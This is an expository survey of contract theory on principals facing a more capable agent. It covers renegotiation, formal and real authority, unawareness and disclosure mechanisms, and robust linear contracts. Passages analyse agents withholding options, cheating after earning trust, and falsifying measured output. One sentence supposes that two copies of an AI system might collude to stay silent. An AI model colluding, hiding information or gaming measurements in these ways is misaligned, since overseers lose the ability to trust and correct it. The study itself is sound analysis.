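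Ilya Segal in 1999, and Hart and Moore in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999), used renegotiation to give the theory of incomplete contracts a firmer foundation. In their models, one of many possible jobs will turn out to be the right one, and the parties can't commit not to renegotiate. Roughly, a contract can let a party name the job, but he can name a wasteful one as a threat and then bargain over what to do instead. The more jobs there are, the easier it is to find a useful threat whether or not anyone has invested, so the contract rewards investment less. With enough jobs, the best contract is hardly better than none.

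Maskin and Tirole question whether rational people would leave themselves open to renegotiation. The parties could register the contract publicly and add a clause that lets either collect a large penalty from the other by producing evidence of a second contract, which would make both afraid to sign one.

They also prove that renegotiation need not matter if the parties dislike risk even slightly and there is no limit on penalties. The printer can then pay the publisher the fine for a failed challenge, as long as the size of the fine is random. Suppose the fine averages $30,000 but varies so widely that the publisher would be just as happy without it. For a printer who dislikes risk as much as she does, paying it is roughly as bad as losing $60,000 for certain. The fine therefore strongly deters him from challenging falsely without giving her a reason to make a valid challenge fail. This answers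 the mathematical objection, but it requires people who can pay enormous sums, so it would not work for someone like Myerson's penniless manager.

Philippe Aghion and co-authors raised a different objection in 2012. The mechanism assumes that both parties know the true payoffs and that each knows that the other knows. Suppose instead that the two values of the special edition are equally likely, and that each party gets a separate estimate that is right 99 times out of 100. The contract fixes the cash offer at $18,000, and the publisher always reports her estimate honestly. The printer's estimate is $20,000, but she announces $14,000. Since she is honest, he concludes that her estimate was $14,000. If he challenges her, the most she can infer is that his estimate was higher. The two estimates would then conflict, so she would consider both values equally likely and the edition worth $17,000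 on average. She would take the $18,000, and he would pay the fine.

So he never challenges, and a publisher who sees $20,000 can safely announce $14,000, which means honesty is no longer an equilibrium. The same would happen if the estimates were right 999,999 times in a million, because two conflicting estimates of equal quality cancel out. Aghion and his co-authors showed that such small doubts are a general problem for this family of mechanisms. Experimenters have since tested the mechanisms on people in laboratories.

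### When only the agent can foresee the payoffs

The theorem's critics still assume that both parties have roughly the same understanding of their situation. Maskin and Tirole assume that the parties have the same beliefs about the possible payoffs when they sign, that both learn the true payoffs later, and that a court can verify which actions are feasible. If only the agent can foresee the payoffs, the parties do not share beliefs when they sign. If he is also the only one who can recognise the payoffs later, the court's ability to verify actions is of little use.

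Maskin and Tirole's parties are aware of every possible payoff but can't describe what would produce it, as Pram and Schipper (2025) point out in *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness*. The principal here doesn't know which payoffs are possible when she signs, so she can't write a contract in terms of them. Maskin and Tirole conjecture that their theorem would still hold if the parties disagreed about probabilities, but such parties would still share a list of possibilities.

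Later, the principal can't check what the agent tells her. Under the two-line contract, a publisher who can't distinguish a job worth $10,000 from a worthless one has to either pay $9,900 for any job the printer names or refuse them all. The longer mechanism doesn't help her either. A court could confirm that a missing option was feasible only after someone mentioned it, and the only person who knows about it may prefer to keep quiet.

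The principal could instead make the announcement herself and let the agent challenge it. He would then have a reason to point out her mistakes, but she would make many, and he would collect the fine each time, so she would not sign the contract if she expected this.

Maskin and Tirole also conjecture that the theorem extends to cases where one party has private information after the event. That would not help a principal who doesn't know the possibilities, though it might help one who knows them but not which one has occurred.

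### Formal and real authority

The holder of a residual control right can wait and see before deciding, which seems to avoid these problems, but an agent who out-thinks his principal violates two of Grossman and Hart's assumptions. The first is that both managers are equally well informed when the time comes to decide. The second is that choosing takes no special skill, so an owner can hire any of a large number of subordinates to carry out her wishes.

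Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, study an owner who may not know what to choose. They distinguish formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (effective control over the decision). A board that approves whatever the chief executive proposes has only formal authority.

In their basic model, a principal and an agent choose one of several projects or none. The projects all look alike until somebody investigates, and some are so bad that nobody would pick one at random. The principal's favourite project earns her *B*, and the agent's favourite earns her α*B* on average, where α is between 0 and 1 and measures how well his choice suits her. The agent gets a private benefit *b* from his own favourite and β*b* on average from hers. Each puts effort into investigating, and the principal learns all the payoffs with probability *E* and the agent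 with probability *e*. Anyone whose investigation fails learns nothing from it.

Suppose the principal has the formal right to decide. If she is informed, she picks her favourite. If only the agent is informed, he proposes his favourite, and she approves it because α*B* is better than nothing. Leaving aside the cost of investigating, she can expect

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*.

If the agent has the right, he picks his favourite whenever he is informed, and follows her suggestion when only she is. She can then expect

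*e*α*B* + (1 − *e*)*EB*.

For given values of *E* and *e*, the difference between the two is *Ee*(1 − α)*B*, which is what the control right is worth to her. The right matters only when both are informed and disagree, because if only one of them is informed, that person's choice is adopted no matter who holds the formal right.

The table shows the principal's expected payoff when *B* is $100, α is 0.6 and the agent is informed 90% of the time.

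| Chance that the principal is informed | She has the right | The agent has the right | Value of the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $77.00 | $59.00 | $18.00 |
| 5% | $56.30 | $54.50 | $1.80 |
| 0% | $54.00 | $54.00 | $0.00 |

Keeping the right can also make the agent less useful, because he has less reason to investigate if the principal might overrule him. An extra unit of *e* is worth (1 − *E*)*b* to him when the principal has the right and (1 − β*E*)*b* when he has it. The second amount is larger whenever β is below 1. If keeping the right lowered the agent's chance of being informed from 90% to 86%, the principal in the 5% row would expect $54.02, slightly less than if she had given the right away.

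Formal authority can still be useful to an uninformed principal if the agent can present evidence. Aghion and Tirole consider a case with three serious projects, one of which would lose the principal money, though she doesn't know which. She can refuse to approve anything until the agent shows that his proposal isn't the bad one. This works only if she can verify his evidence, and an agent who reasons far better than she does may well produce evidence that she can't check.

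Rubber-stamping also makes sense only if α is positive. If the agent's favourite project would lose the principal $50 on average, she should refuse every proposal when she is uninformed. If the agent is informed 90% of the time, the right to refuse then saves her $45 on average. But it only lets her stop the agent, so she gives up any good he might have done. She also has to know whether α is positive or negative, which is hard to judge without understanding his proposals.

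When the principal's and agent's interests differ enough, her formal right to decide gives him a reason to withhold information from her. Aghion and Tirole examine this by letting the agent share information that makes the principal's own investigation easier. If she has the formal right, he gains from informing her only if β is greater than *e*. An agent who is informed 90% of the time will therefore help her only if her favourite project gives him more than 90% of what his own would. The better he is at finding things out, the less he gains from informing her. If he has the formal right, he always gains from her being better informed, because she can't overrule him and might have a useful suggestion when he has found nothing.

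### The cost of thinking a contract through

The principal could try to foresee more before she signs. Tirole (2008), in *Cognition and Incomplete Contracts*, observes that thinking about contingencies, designing clauses for them and working out their implications takes effort, so the parties rely on heuristics and leave gaps. An earlier version, *Bounded Rationality and Incomplete Contracts* (2007), argues that the parties may also think too much and write contracts that are too complete.

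Suppose a publisher orders a standard binding that has a 20% chance of being wrong for the book. The right binding would be worth $11,000 more to her and cost the same to make. If she discovers the mistake halfway through the job, the change costs $1,000 and the printer demands half of the remaining $10,000, so she gains $5,000. If she had thought of it beforehand, she would have ordered the right binding and gained the full $11,000. Thinking ahead is worth $6,000 to her when the standard binding is wrong, or $1,200 on average. Together, she and the printer gain only $200 on average, from avoiding the cost of the change, because the rest of her gain is money the printer would otherwise have got. If the thinking costs $1,000, she will do it, and the pair will be $800 worse off.

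This calculation changes if the agent can think through contingencies with almost no effort. The principal has more to fear from a gap, since the agent may have found it first, but thinking takes her as much effort as ever and may not reveal the same gaps. Tirole argues that thinking naturally leads to adverse selection, the problem of dealing with someone whose private information affects the value of the deal. Here that information is about the contract itself. If an agent who has thought harder than the principal sends her a draft, she should wonder why he is content with it, but she can't tell from the draft whether he has found a gap or where it is.

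Tirole also argues that long-term relationships and ownership can make contracts less complete, as well as being responses to incomplete contracts. An owner who expects to decide later has less reason to work out now what she would want. Waiting saves effort if she will understand the choice when it arrives. Otherwise, she has put off the thinking until the agent knows the options and she has only the right to say yes or no.

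## Contracting when the agent knows of actions the designer has not conceived

An owner who keeps the right to decide can approve or refuse only the options she knows about. If the agent knows of others, he chooses which of them to tell her about. His choice depends on whether he gains by telling her, and under the usual contracts he often gains more by staying silent.

### Being unaware and being unsure

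Pram and Schipper explain unawareness with the example of a building site. A builder who tells the buyer that a job will cost at least $1 million gives her information by ruling out every lower figure. Suppose he instead tells her that anyone digging near the railway station may or may not find an unexploded bomb from the Second World War, and that making it safe would delay the work. This is true whatever lies under the ground, so it rules nothing out, but a buyer who had never thought about bombs still learns that there could be one. She couldn't have asked about bombs in her tender before, but now she can ask every builder what clearance would cost and draw conclusions if one doesn't answer.

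Theorists call her earlier state unawareness, and rank states of awareness by what a person in each can describe. One state is higher than another if it covers everything the other covers and more. If two people each know of something the other has missed, neither person's state is higher. Pram and Schipper give an example with three cost items, which appear in the table as parts of a building job.

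| Item | Builder 1 at first | Builder 2 at first | Builder 1 after pooling | Builder 2 after pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic diversion | $23,000 | not considered | $23,000 | $19,000 |
| Concrete | $41,000 | $38,000 | $41,000 | $38,000 |
| Bomb clearance | not considered | $29,000 | $16,000 | $29,000 |
| Total | $64,000 | $67,000 | $80,000 | $86,000 |

The pooled level is the lowest one that covers everything either builder has thought of. A builder in this model can leave an item out, but he is never wrong about the items he includes. He can't conceive of anything above his own level, so it doesn't occur to him that the other builder might know more. Pram and Schipper's main result depends on the fact that a builder can hide what he is aware of but can't fake awareness, because he has to think of a thing before he can mention it.

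### Which options the agent mentions

The simplest case involves no payments. Auster and Pavoni (2023), in *Optimal Delegation and Information Transmission under Limited Awareness*, study a principal who lists the actions an agent may take and lets him choose among them. She needs his judgement because only he will learn which action suits the circumstances, but he always wants a higher action than she does. She can permit only actions she knows of. Before she writes the list, and before he learns the circumstances, he can tell her about more actions.

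Suppose a director lets a purchasing manager choose a machine. The manager's ideal price is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $100,000, and the director's is always $10,000 lower. Each one's loss is the square of the difference between the price paid and their own ideal price. If the director knew of every machine, she would let the manager buy any machine costing up to $80,000, because when his ideal price is at least $80,000, it averages $90,000 and hers averages $80,000.

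Now suppose she knows of machines at every price up to $70,000 but has never heard of two others, at $80,000 and $88,000. If the manager mentions both, she permits the first and forbids the second. If he mentions only the $88,000 machine, she permits it, because $88,000 is $8,000 away from the limit she would like, while stopping at $70,000 would be $10,000 away. The manager loses an option he would sometimes have wanted, but on average he comes out ahead.

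If there were a machine at every price and she knew of none near her limit, he would do best to hide those between about $71,700 and $88,300 and tell her about the rest. His list would be long and seem frank, but it would omit the machines around the option that mattered most to her. The omitted range widens as their interests diverge. If she already knows of the $80,000 machine, he gains nothing by hiding the others and may as well tell her everything.

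A director who was only unsure whether the $80,000 machine existed could protect herself by permitting everything in the hole. Auster and Pavoni show that under their assumptions she would never lose by doing this, though the manager might still get her to set a slightly higher limit by keeping her in doubt. An unaware director can't take this precaution because she doesn't know what to add to the list.

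Some evidence for this pattern comes from related work by Auster and Pavoni, who surveyed about 1,400 Italian retail investors. The less knowledgeable investors reported that advisers had offered them fewer products, which they also perceived as more extreme. This evidence is suggestive at best because it relies on the investors' own accounts.

The director could list forbidden actions instead, but then the manager has no reason to tell her about actions she hasn't thought of, since he is already free to take them. For example, if an employer only bans his staff from shaking their pedometers, they can still attach them to a dog.

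She could also keep a short list of permitted actions and let the manager propose others once he knows the circumstances. For a given initial disclosure, Auster and Pavoni find conditions under which this clause always benefits her. But the clause also gives him a reason to disclose less at the start, because he can save some options for later. When he does propose something, she can infer that he prefers it to everything on the list. She can't infer anything from the other actions he could have proposed, because she doesn't know what they are. She therefore accepts many of his proposals, which benefits both of them in the model. However, the model assumes that she fully understands an action as soon as he names it.

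### When the agent gains by speaking up

Payments give the agent another reason to speak, but only in one direction. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (Francetich and Schipper, 2025) studies a buyer who offers a menu of quantities and payments to a supplier with private costs, some of which the buyer hasn't conceived of. The supplier can tell her about them before she writes the menu. The reasoning is easier to follow with a single object and a single price.

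Suppose the object is worth $100 to the buyer, and she thinks it costs the supplier either $50 or $60 to make, with equal probability. She offers $60, which he accepts at either cost, and she earns $40. An offer of $50 would succeed only half the time and earn her $25 on average.

Suppose his cost is $70 because of a difficulty she hasn't thought of. He would refuse $60, so he tells her about the difficulty. If she then considers all three costs equally likely, her best offer is $70. A supplier whose cost is $50 would mention the difficulty too, even though he doesn't face it, because the higher price raises his profit from $10 to $20.

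Now suppose the agent's cost is $20 because he has found a method the designer has never heard of. She offers $60, so he makes $40. He doesn't tell her about the method, because doing so can't raise the price and might lower it. If it led her to believe that the chance of a $20 cost was 60%, she would offer $20 and he would make nothing.

Francetich and Schipper prove that this pattern is general. If the buyer is unaware only of higher costs, every supplier with one of those costs discloses it. With three possible costs, the lower-cost suppliers also disclose, but with more than three, some of them may not. If she is unaware only of lower costs, no supplier discloses anything. A buyer who asks about a known risk and gets no answer can assume the worst, but this buyer can't learn from silence because she doesn't know there is a question to ask.

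An agent who out-thinks his principal will often resemble the $20 supplier, since much of his advantage is knowing cheaper ways to do things. If the cheaper method produces the same object, the buyer only overpays. She may do much worse if it produces a different object that merely meets the specification.

Most earlier work on contracts and unawareness deals with the reverse case, in which the principal knows more. In 2012, Ernst-Ludwig von Thadden and Xiaojian Zhao studied a principal who is aware of actions the agent hasn't thought of. She too may keep quiet, because although telling him might help him do the job better, she would then have to pay him enough to prefer the right action to all the others he now knows about. Myerson's example of the penniless manager shows how much she might save by not telling him. The investors have to offer the manager $60 in expected pay only because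 he knows how to abuse his position, and he would have been diligent for almost nothing if the abuse had never occurred to him.

### Paying for disclosure

Economists often argue that auctions suit standard goods and that negotiation suits complicated ones, because a buyer who negotiates can use the contractors' expertise. In 2024, the US Department of Defense, NASA and the General Services Administration proposed a ban on buying complex design and construction services through reverse auctions, in which sellers compete to offer the lowest price. Pram and Schipper try to combine the advantages of both methods by making the exchange of ideas part of the auction.

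An ordinary auction discourages people from sharing what they know. Suppose a plot of land is worth $3 million to Adam. Beth sees no use for it because it hasn't occurred to her that a railway station might be built nearby. If it had, she would value the land at $2 million. In a second-price auction, Adam gets the land for nothing if he keeps quiet about the station, and pays $2 million if he mentions it.

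To get Adam to speak, the designer has to compensate him for what he might lose by speaking. Paying him whatever his disclosure adds to the total value of the outcome would give him nothing, because the land goes to him either way and the disclosure therefore adds no value.

Pram and Schipper's mechanism does this in several rounds:

- Everyone reports what the possible outcomes are worth to them, along with the considerations behind their figures. Adam reports $3 million and mentions the station. Beth reports zero.
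- A mediator pools the considerations that anyone has mentioned and announces them to everybody.
- Everyone elaborates on their first report, without contradicting it, to take account of the whole list. Beth now reports $2 million. If somebody adds a new consideration, the mediator announces that too, and they report again.
- When nobody has anything to change, the mediator picks the outcome with the highest total reported value.

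If people are honest, this takes at most three rounds, and the last one only confirms the second.

The mediator then calculates VCG payments from the final reports and adds a disclosure payment if exactly one person was first to report at the final level of awareness. That person receives the most he could have lost by raising awareness to that level, calculated over all the values the participants might have had, and the others share the cost equally. If Adam and Beth could have only the values above, the disclosure payment is $2 million, so Adam pays $2 million for the land and gets the same amount back from Beth.

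The theorem is that each participant does best at every stage, as far as he can then foresee, by being honest and disclosing everything, whatever the others do. The outcome is the best available given everything anybody knew, even if the designer knew none of it beforehand. She promises only to choose the outcome with the highest total value and to follow the payment formula, and a court can check afterwards that she did. The disclosure payments pass between the participants and cancel out, so a version based on Clarke's payments never leaves the designer with a deficit.

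This works because people can't mention something they haven't thought of. The designer only has to worry that they will leave out things they have thought of, and a large enough payment prevents that.

People like Beth bear the cost. She joins the auction expecting to pay nothing but leaves without the land and $2 million poorer. Pram and Schipper acknowledge the problem and note that someone who suspects others know more than she does might refuse to take part.

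A version for procurement avoids this. The buyer pays for disclosure, and no seller can lose by taking part. The lowest bidder wins and receives the second-lowest bid. In the building example, builder 1 gets the job at $86,000 and makes a profit of $6,000. Neither builder earns a disclosure payment, because neither mentioned all three items at the start.

Pram and Schipper's real-world example is the first American stealth aircraft. In 1975, an engineer at Lockheed came across a Soviet mathematician's work that showed how to calculate the radar visibility of a surface. Lockheed beat Northrop in the competition for a demonstrator contract, and neither firm saw the other's design. Pram and Schipper ask whether the military should have shown Lockheed's idea to Northrop and compensated Lockheed, perhaps getting the aircraft at a lower cost.

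### One agent far ahead of everyone else

Each builder understands part of the situation. The theorem's conditions apply differently when a principal deals with a much more capable agent who understands nearly all of it.

Paying only a unique discloser causes no difficulty. An agent who is far ahead will usually be the only one with anything to disclose. If two agents know the same thing and both disclose it, neither is paid, but each still has a reason to speak, because if he stayed silent the other would collect the payment partly at his expense. But the proof covers only agents who decide separately, and two copies of the same AI system might keep quiet together.

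The size of the payments is more of a problem. Pram and Schipper's *Supplementary Appendix to "Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness"* (2025) describes two bidders who could each value an object at $1 or $2. The first actually values it at $1 and the second at $2. The first adds to his report that there may or may not be life on Mars. This changes nobody's value for the object, but because it raises the level of awareness and only he mentioned it, he collects $1 from the second bidder, who ends up paying $2 instead of $1.

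The problem grows if he makes more remarks of this kind, because the formula bases each level's payment on the payments for the levels below it. Ten such remarks would earn him $10, although nobody thinks the object is worth more than $2.

The appendix fixes the Mars example by paying nothing for a disclosure that changes neither the possible outcomes nor anybody's value for them. But a remark that could change one bidder's value by a cent still counts as relevant. The speaker would earn about $1 for it, because the payment depends on the most the speaker could have lost over all possible values, and the cent hardly affects that. An agent who can think of more considerations than everybody else combined could make many such remarks. A stricter filter would have its own drawback, since Pram and Schipper point out that a consideration that looks irrelevant by itself may matter a lot when combined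 with what others know.

The theorem also assumes private values, which means that once people have heard about a consideration, each of them can tell what the outcomes are worth to him without knowing what the others know. This is plausible for Beth and the railway station, but much less so if a contractor reveals a new kind of bridge and only he knows how likely it is to crack. The bridge's value to the buyer then depends on the contractor's private information, and Philippe Jehiel and Benny Moldovanu showed in 2001 that it is generally impossible to guarantee the best outcome in such cases. Pram and Schipper avoid that result because nobody can exaggerate his awareness, but the contractor can exaggerate his confidence in the bridge.

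Even with private values, people who become aware of something have to work out how it affects them. Pram and Schipper assume that they do this at once, and list the assumption among the model's shortcomings because the task may take a lot of effort. The mediator also needs to know the range of values people might have after a disclosure to set the payment. If he makes the range too narrow, the payment may be too small to make the agent speak, and if he makes it too wide, the others overpay. When one agent is aware of far more than everyone else, he may be the only person who knows the right range.

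In 2020, Fabian Herweg and Klaus Schmidt proposed a procurement mechanism for sellers who notice flaws in the buyer's design, in which a neutral arbitrator checks the sellers' claims. Francetich and Schipper object that the mechanism works only if the flaws can be verified afterwards, whereas empirical studies find that the parties often still disagree about them.

Evan Piermont's 2024 work is closer to the case of one principal and one capable agent. In each of several rounds, a single expert can reveal a new contingency to a decision maker, who proposes a contract that takes it into account. The expert then accepts or rejects the contract. Piermont shows that this can lead to efficient outcomes. If a rejection leaves the old contract in force, revealing a contingency can't make the expert worse off. But the decision maker still has to understand each contingency well enough to write the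 next contract.

### Why principals relax rules that work

Principals often learn about an unknown action only when an agent uses it. In Philippe Jehiel and Andrew Newman's model, a rule that deters cheating therefore also removes the evidence that cheating is possible. Later principals see no cheating and switch to a cheaper rule that they think is sufficient, and agents start cheating again.

In a simplified version of the model, a project earns 0.8 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The agent chooses the probability of success *e*, at a cost to himself of *e*²/2, and the principal pays him *w* for a success. He maximises *we* − *e*²/2, so he sets *e* equal to *w*. The principal then earns *w*(0.8 − *w*) on average. Her best choice is to pay 0.4, which earns her 0.16.

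But suppose the agent can put the same effort into a harmful scheme of his own, which gives him a private benefit of 0.5 if it works and leaves the principal with nothing. He prefers the scheme when she pays only 0.4 for success, so she has to pay 0.5 to deter him from it. He then succeeds half the time, and she earns 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15.

| Contract | Pay for success | Principal earns if no harmful action exists | Principal earns if one exists |
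|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Safe | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

If she assigns probability *p* to there being no harmful action, the cheap contract earns her 0.16*p* on average. This is more than 0.15 when *p* is above 93.75%, in which case she leaves the loophole open. She is aware of the harmful action but unsure whether it exists.

Suppose the harmful action exists and everybody uses the safe contract. Half the projects succeed, exactly as they would if the harmful action didn't exist. A new principal finds no cheating in the record. If she started out 95% sure that no harmful action exists, she should still be 95% sure, though if she is careless, she may take the lack of cheating as further reassurance. She switches to the cheap contract, which she expects to earn her 0.152, and the agent starts cheating.

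Her first project fails. An honest agent would also have failed 60% of the time under the cheap contract, but a cheating one always fails, so her confidence that the agent is honest drops from 95% to about 92%. That is low enough that she returns to the safe contract. She then learns nothing more, because honest and cheating agents behave the same way under it. She will keep using the safe contract, but her successor may know only that it costs more and that nobody has cheated lately.

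The principal could gain 0.01 or lose 0.15 by switching. With a 95% chance of the gain, switching is still better on average, but a principal who judged contracts by their worst case would never switch.

She can't settle the question by asking the agent. If he has a harmful action, he expects 0.125 under either contract, so he gains nothing by telling her. If he has none, he expects 0.08 under the cheap contract and 0.125 under the safe one, so he wants her to believe he could cheat. She should therefore discount any warning he can't prove.

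The principal returns to the safe contract in this cycle only because the agent cheats at the first opportunity. She assumes that an agent who could cheat always would, so a single success under the cheap contract convinces her that no harmful action exists. An agent who understood her reasoning could work honestly until his first success and cheat from then on, and she would blame every later failure on bad luck.

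## Contracts with a guarantee against unknown actions

Jehiel and Newman's principal knows which harmful action the agent might take, but a principal with a cleverer agent may be unable to name the action or assign it a probability. *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll, 2015) works out what contract she should write. Carroll's principal knows some of the agent's actions and accepts that any others may exist. She judges a contract by its worst-case guarantee, which is her lowest expected payoff across all action sets that include the known actions.

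Carroll concludes that the principal should use a linear contract, which pays the agent a fixed share of output. No other contract gives her a better guarantee, unless she randomizes the terms.

### What a fixed share guarantees

In Carroll's model, an action is a probability distribution over output, together with a cost to the agent. The principal sees the output but not the action. Output and the agent's pay are never negative, and both parties care only about the money they make on average.

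Suppose the principal knows of one action, which produces $1,000 on average and costs the agent $250. She offers him half the output, so the known action would earn him $250 after costs. He may have other actions, but he will only choose one that earns him at least that much after costs, so his pay must average at least $250. She keeps a dollar for every dollar she pays him, so she also gets at least $250 on average, whichever action he takes.

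With a share α, she keeps (1 − α)/α dollars for every dollar she pays. Her guarantee is therefore

(1 − α)/α × (1000α − 250) = (1 − α)(1000 − 250/α).

| Agent's share | Principal's payoff if he has only the known action | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | $750 | $0 |
| 40% | $600 | $225 |
| 50% | $500 | $250 |
| 60% | $400 | $233 |
| 75% | $250 | $167 |

The best share is the square root of cost divided by output, √(250/1000), which is one half. It guarantees the principal only $250, because the agent might have a free action that produces just over $500. A 25% share would earn her the whole surplus if the known action were the only one. But it leaves the agent with no gain from that action, so he would prefer a free action that produced almost nothing.

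If she knows several actions, she bases the share on the one with the largest gap between the square root of its output and the square root of its cost. This isn't always the action with the largest surplus. Suppose she also knows of one that produces $400 at a cost of $16. Its surplus is only $384, but a 20% share guarantees her $256.

A single unknown action is enough to reduce the principal's payoff to the guarantee. Carroll also considers a principal who knows that the agent can't produce high output without effort. The best contract in that case still pays the agent a share of output, possibly plus a constant.

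### Why other contracts do no better

Suppose output can only be $0, $500 or $1,500, and the known action produces each of the two higher amounts half the time. The principal offers a bonus of $1,000 for an output of $1,500 and nothing otherwise. If the agent has only the known action, the principal pays $500 on average, the same as with a half share. But the agent may also have a free action that produces $1,500 slightly more than a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise. He then takes it because it earns him just over $250 on average, and the principal is left with about $125.

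Carroll's proof shows how to improve on any such contract. The first step is to mark, on a graph of pay against output, the worst average result that the agent might choose, which here is an output of $375 and pay of $250. The second is to draw a straight line through that point that never falls below the contract. This line is the improved contract, and here it pays two thirds of output.

The line never pays less than the bonus scheme, so the agent gains at least as much from the known action as before. Here his gain rises from $250 to $417. The line also fixes the principal's profit at half of his pay, so it guarantees her $208 instead of $125. She can then raise her guarantee to $250 by lowering the agent's share from two thirds to one half. With some contracts, the line also pays a constant at zero output, which she can drop without changing the agent's choice.

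A linear contract also protects a principal who knows every action and its average output, but not how widely the output varies. In *Simple versus Optimal Contracts*, Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen (2018) show that it again gives her the best worst-case payoff, because she keeps a fixed share of output and so her average payoff doesn't depend on the variation. *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* (2026) extends this result to contracts that reward several outcomes at once.

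A principal who knows the whole situation can lose a lot by using a linear contract. According to *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), the worst-case shortfall of linear contracts relative to the optimal contract grows in proportion to the number of actions.

### Drawing the share at random

Kambhampati (2022) proves in *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem* that the principal can usually do better by tossing a coin between the best share and a slightly smaller one. In the first example, she could toss a coin between 50% and 40% and show the agent the result before he acts.

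The worst unknown action against a 50% share is a free one that produces $500. Against a 40% share alone, it is a free one that produces $375. But an agent who has both actions available would never choose the $375 action, since the $500 action is also free and pays him more under either share. Output therefore averages at least $500 whichever share the coin selects. The principal keeps at least $250 under the 50% share and $300 under the 40% share, so her guarantee is the average, $275.

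*Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts* (Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues, 2025) finds the best lottery over contracts and shows that it needs only linear ones. In the example, the principal draws a share between zero and about 62%, with larger shares somewhat more likely, and her guarantee rises to about $382. Around 30% of the draws give the agent less than a 25% share, too little to make the known action worth his while. The principal has no reason to cheat on the draw, because every share in the range earns her the same against the worst action set. The gain from randomising can be arbitrarily large when the known action costs nearly as much as it produces. *Optimal Robust Contract Design* (Peng and Tang, 2024) extends the result to teams.

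The lottery helps only if the agent's action set is fixed before the draw. If the unknown actions can depend on the share he is offered, the guarantee goes back to $250. Kambhampati and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume a fixed set when the uncertainty is about a physical process, such as which agent she happens to get. Letting the actions depend on the share may be more realistic for an agent who reads his contract and then looks for new methods.

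### Firms, searches and repeated contracts

Walton and Carroll (2022), in *A General Framework for Robust Contracting Models*, identify two conditions under which a fixed share still gives the best guarantee when the agent is an organisation. The first, Richness, requires that if the organisation might produce some average output, it might also find any better-paid way of producing the same average. The second, Responsiveness, applies when a new contract pays at least as much as the old one for everything the organisation might have done under the old one. It requires that the organisation still not choose any result it would not have chosen before, unless the new contract raises the pay for that result.

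Walton and Carroll apply this to a principal who hires a supervisor, who in turn hires the agent. A fixed share is best if the supervisor knows everything the agent can do, or if she may know more than the principal but suspects the agent has actions she doesn't know about. A fixed share may not be best if she knows no more than the principal and also plans for the worst, because Responsiveness then no longer holds.

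A fixed share can also be the wrong contract when the agent works differently. In Carroll's model, the agent picks one action and must accept its result. In *Robust Contracting for Sequential Search* (Durandard, Vaidya and Xu, 2025), he tries projects one after another, pays for each, and hands over one result. The principal knows of only one project.

Suppose this project yields either $2,000 or nothing, with equal probability, and costs $250 to try. The principal can offer a debt-like contract in which she keeps the first $1,500 and the agent keeps the rest. If he has no other project, he earns $500 half the time, which on average just covers his cost, and she averages $750, the whole surplus.

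Unknown projects can't reduce this. The agent would earn nothing from a free project certain to yield $1,500 or less, so he has no reason to stop there. The best fixed share guarantees only $500 here. An agent paid half the output would stop searching if he found a project certain to yield just above $1,000.

The same debt contract is nearly worthless to the principal in Carroll's model. If the agent has a free action that produces $2,000 one time in a hundred, he would choose it, because it earns him $5 on average and the known action earns him nothing. The principal would average $15. In the search model, he would try the long shot first and go on to the known project if it failed. She would then average slightly more than $750. To choose between the two contracts, she has to know whether a failed attempt ends the agent's work.

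A principal who hires an agent repeatedly might learn which actions the agent can take. *Robust Contracts with Exploration* (2022) compares several assumptions about how the unknown actions change over time. If the principal can't use what she observes in one period to infer which actions will be available in the next, she does best to offer Carroll's contract every period.

### Losses, private benefits and risk

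Carroll's result relies on limited liability, the rule that the agent's pay can't fall below some minimum. Without that rule, the principal could sell him the business for $750 and let him keep all the output. He would pay this because the known action earns him $750 after costs, and she would get the $750 whatever other actions were available to him. That is three times what the half share guarantees her, but the agent needs enough money to buy the business, which Myerson's penniless manager doesn't have.

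Limited liability becomes a bigger problem if the agent can cause losses. Carroll sets the lowest possible output at zero and notes that, otherwise, the agent's share should apply to output above the lowest possible level. If an unknown action could lose the principal $*L*, the best guarantee becomes

1250 − 2√(250(1000 + *L*)).

This reaches zero when *L* is $562.50. If the agent might be able to cause her a larger loss, no contract guarantees her a profit from hiring him. She has to reward him for avoiding losses as well as for producing output, and this costs more when the possible loss is larger. A very capable agent may well be able to cause losses many times the value of the job.

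The agent might also have actions that benefit him privately, like the abuse in Myerson's example. If such a benefit could be worth up to $110, the best share rises to 60% and the guarantee falls to $160. If it could be worth $750 or more, the guarantee disappears. Carroll accepts that his model doesn't suit an agent who might steal all the output.

Risk aversion is easier to handle. Carroll reports a version of the theorem for people who dislike risk, in which the best contract makes the agent's satisfaction from his pay a linear function of the principal's satisfaction from her profit, so pay may no longer be a fixed share of output. Kambhampati shows that a lottery still helps when the agent dislikes risk, but the principal has to know how the agent values money.

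The guarantee also assumes that the agent knows what his actions will produce on average. Suppose he receives half the output and wrongly believes that a free action will produce $600 on average. He prefers it to the known action because he expects $300 instead of $250. If it actually produces $100, the principal gets $50, well below her guarantee. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026) studies agents who act on mistaken models. It assumes that the principal knows the true model and lets her learn from the agents' responses to different contracts. In this respect, a more capable agent helps the principal, because he is less likely to be wrong about what his actions will do.

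### When measured output is not true output

The guarantee holds because the agent's pay averages at least $250 and the principal keeps a dollar for every dollar she pays, so she also averages at least $250. She keeps that matching dollar only if the output she pays for is the output she values. Carroll lets the contract use other measures as well, but true output must be one of them. In Walton and Carroll's version with physical goods, the contract pays the agent in proportion to what each good is worth to the principal.

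Suppose instead that the principal pays the agent half of a reading of output, and that the agent has an unknown, costless action that pushes the reading to $2,000 while true output is zero. He earns $1,000 from this action, compared with $250 from the known one. The first step of the proof still holds, since he earns at least $250. But the principal pays him $1,000 and receives no output.

A smaller share reduces her loss, but the agent is still tempted to falsify the reading. At any positive share, he earns more from a false reading of $2,000, which costs him nothing, than from an honest reading of $1,000, which costs him $250. The debt contract fails too, because it would pay him $500 for the false reading.

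If any reading can occur with any true output, the same argument applies to every contract that ever pays anything. The agent may have a free action that produces the best-paying reading and no true output. The most the principal can guarantee herself is then zero, by offering no pay. A lottery over contracts doesn't help, because every paying contract in it has the same weakness.

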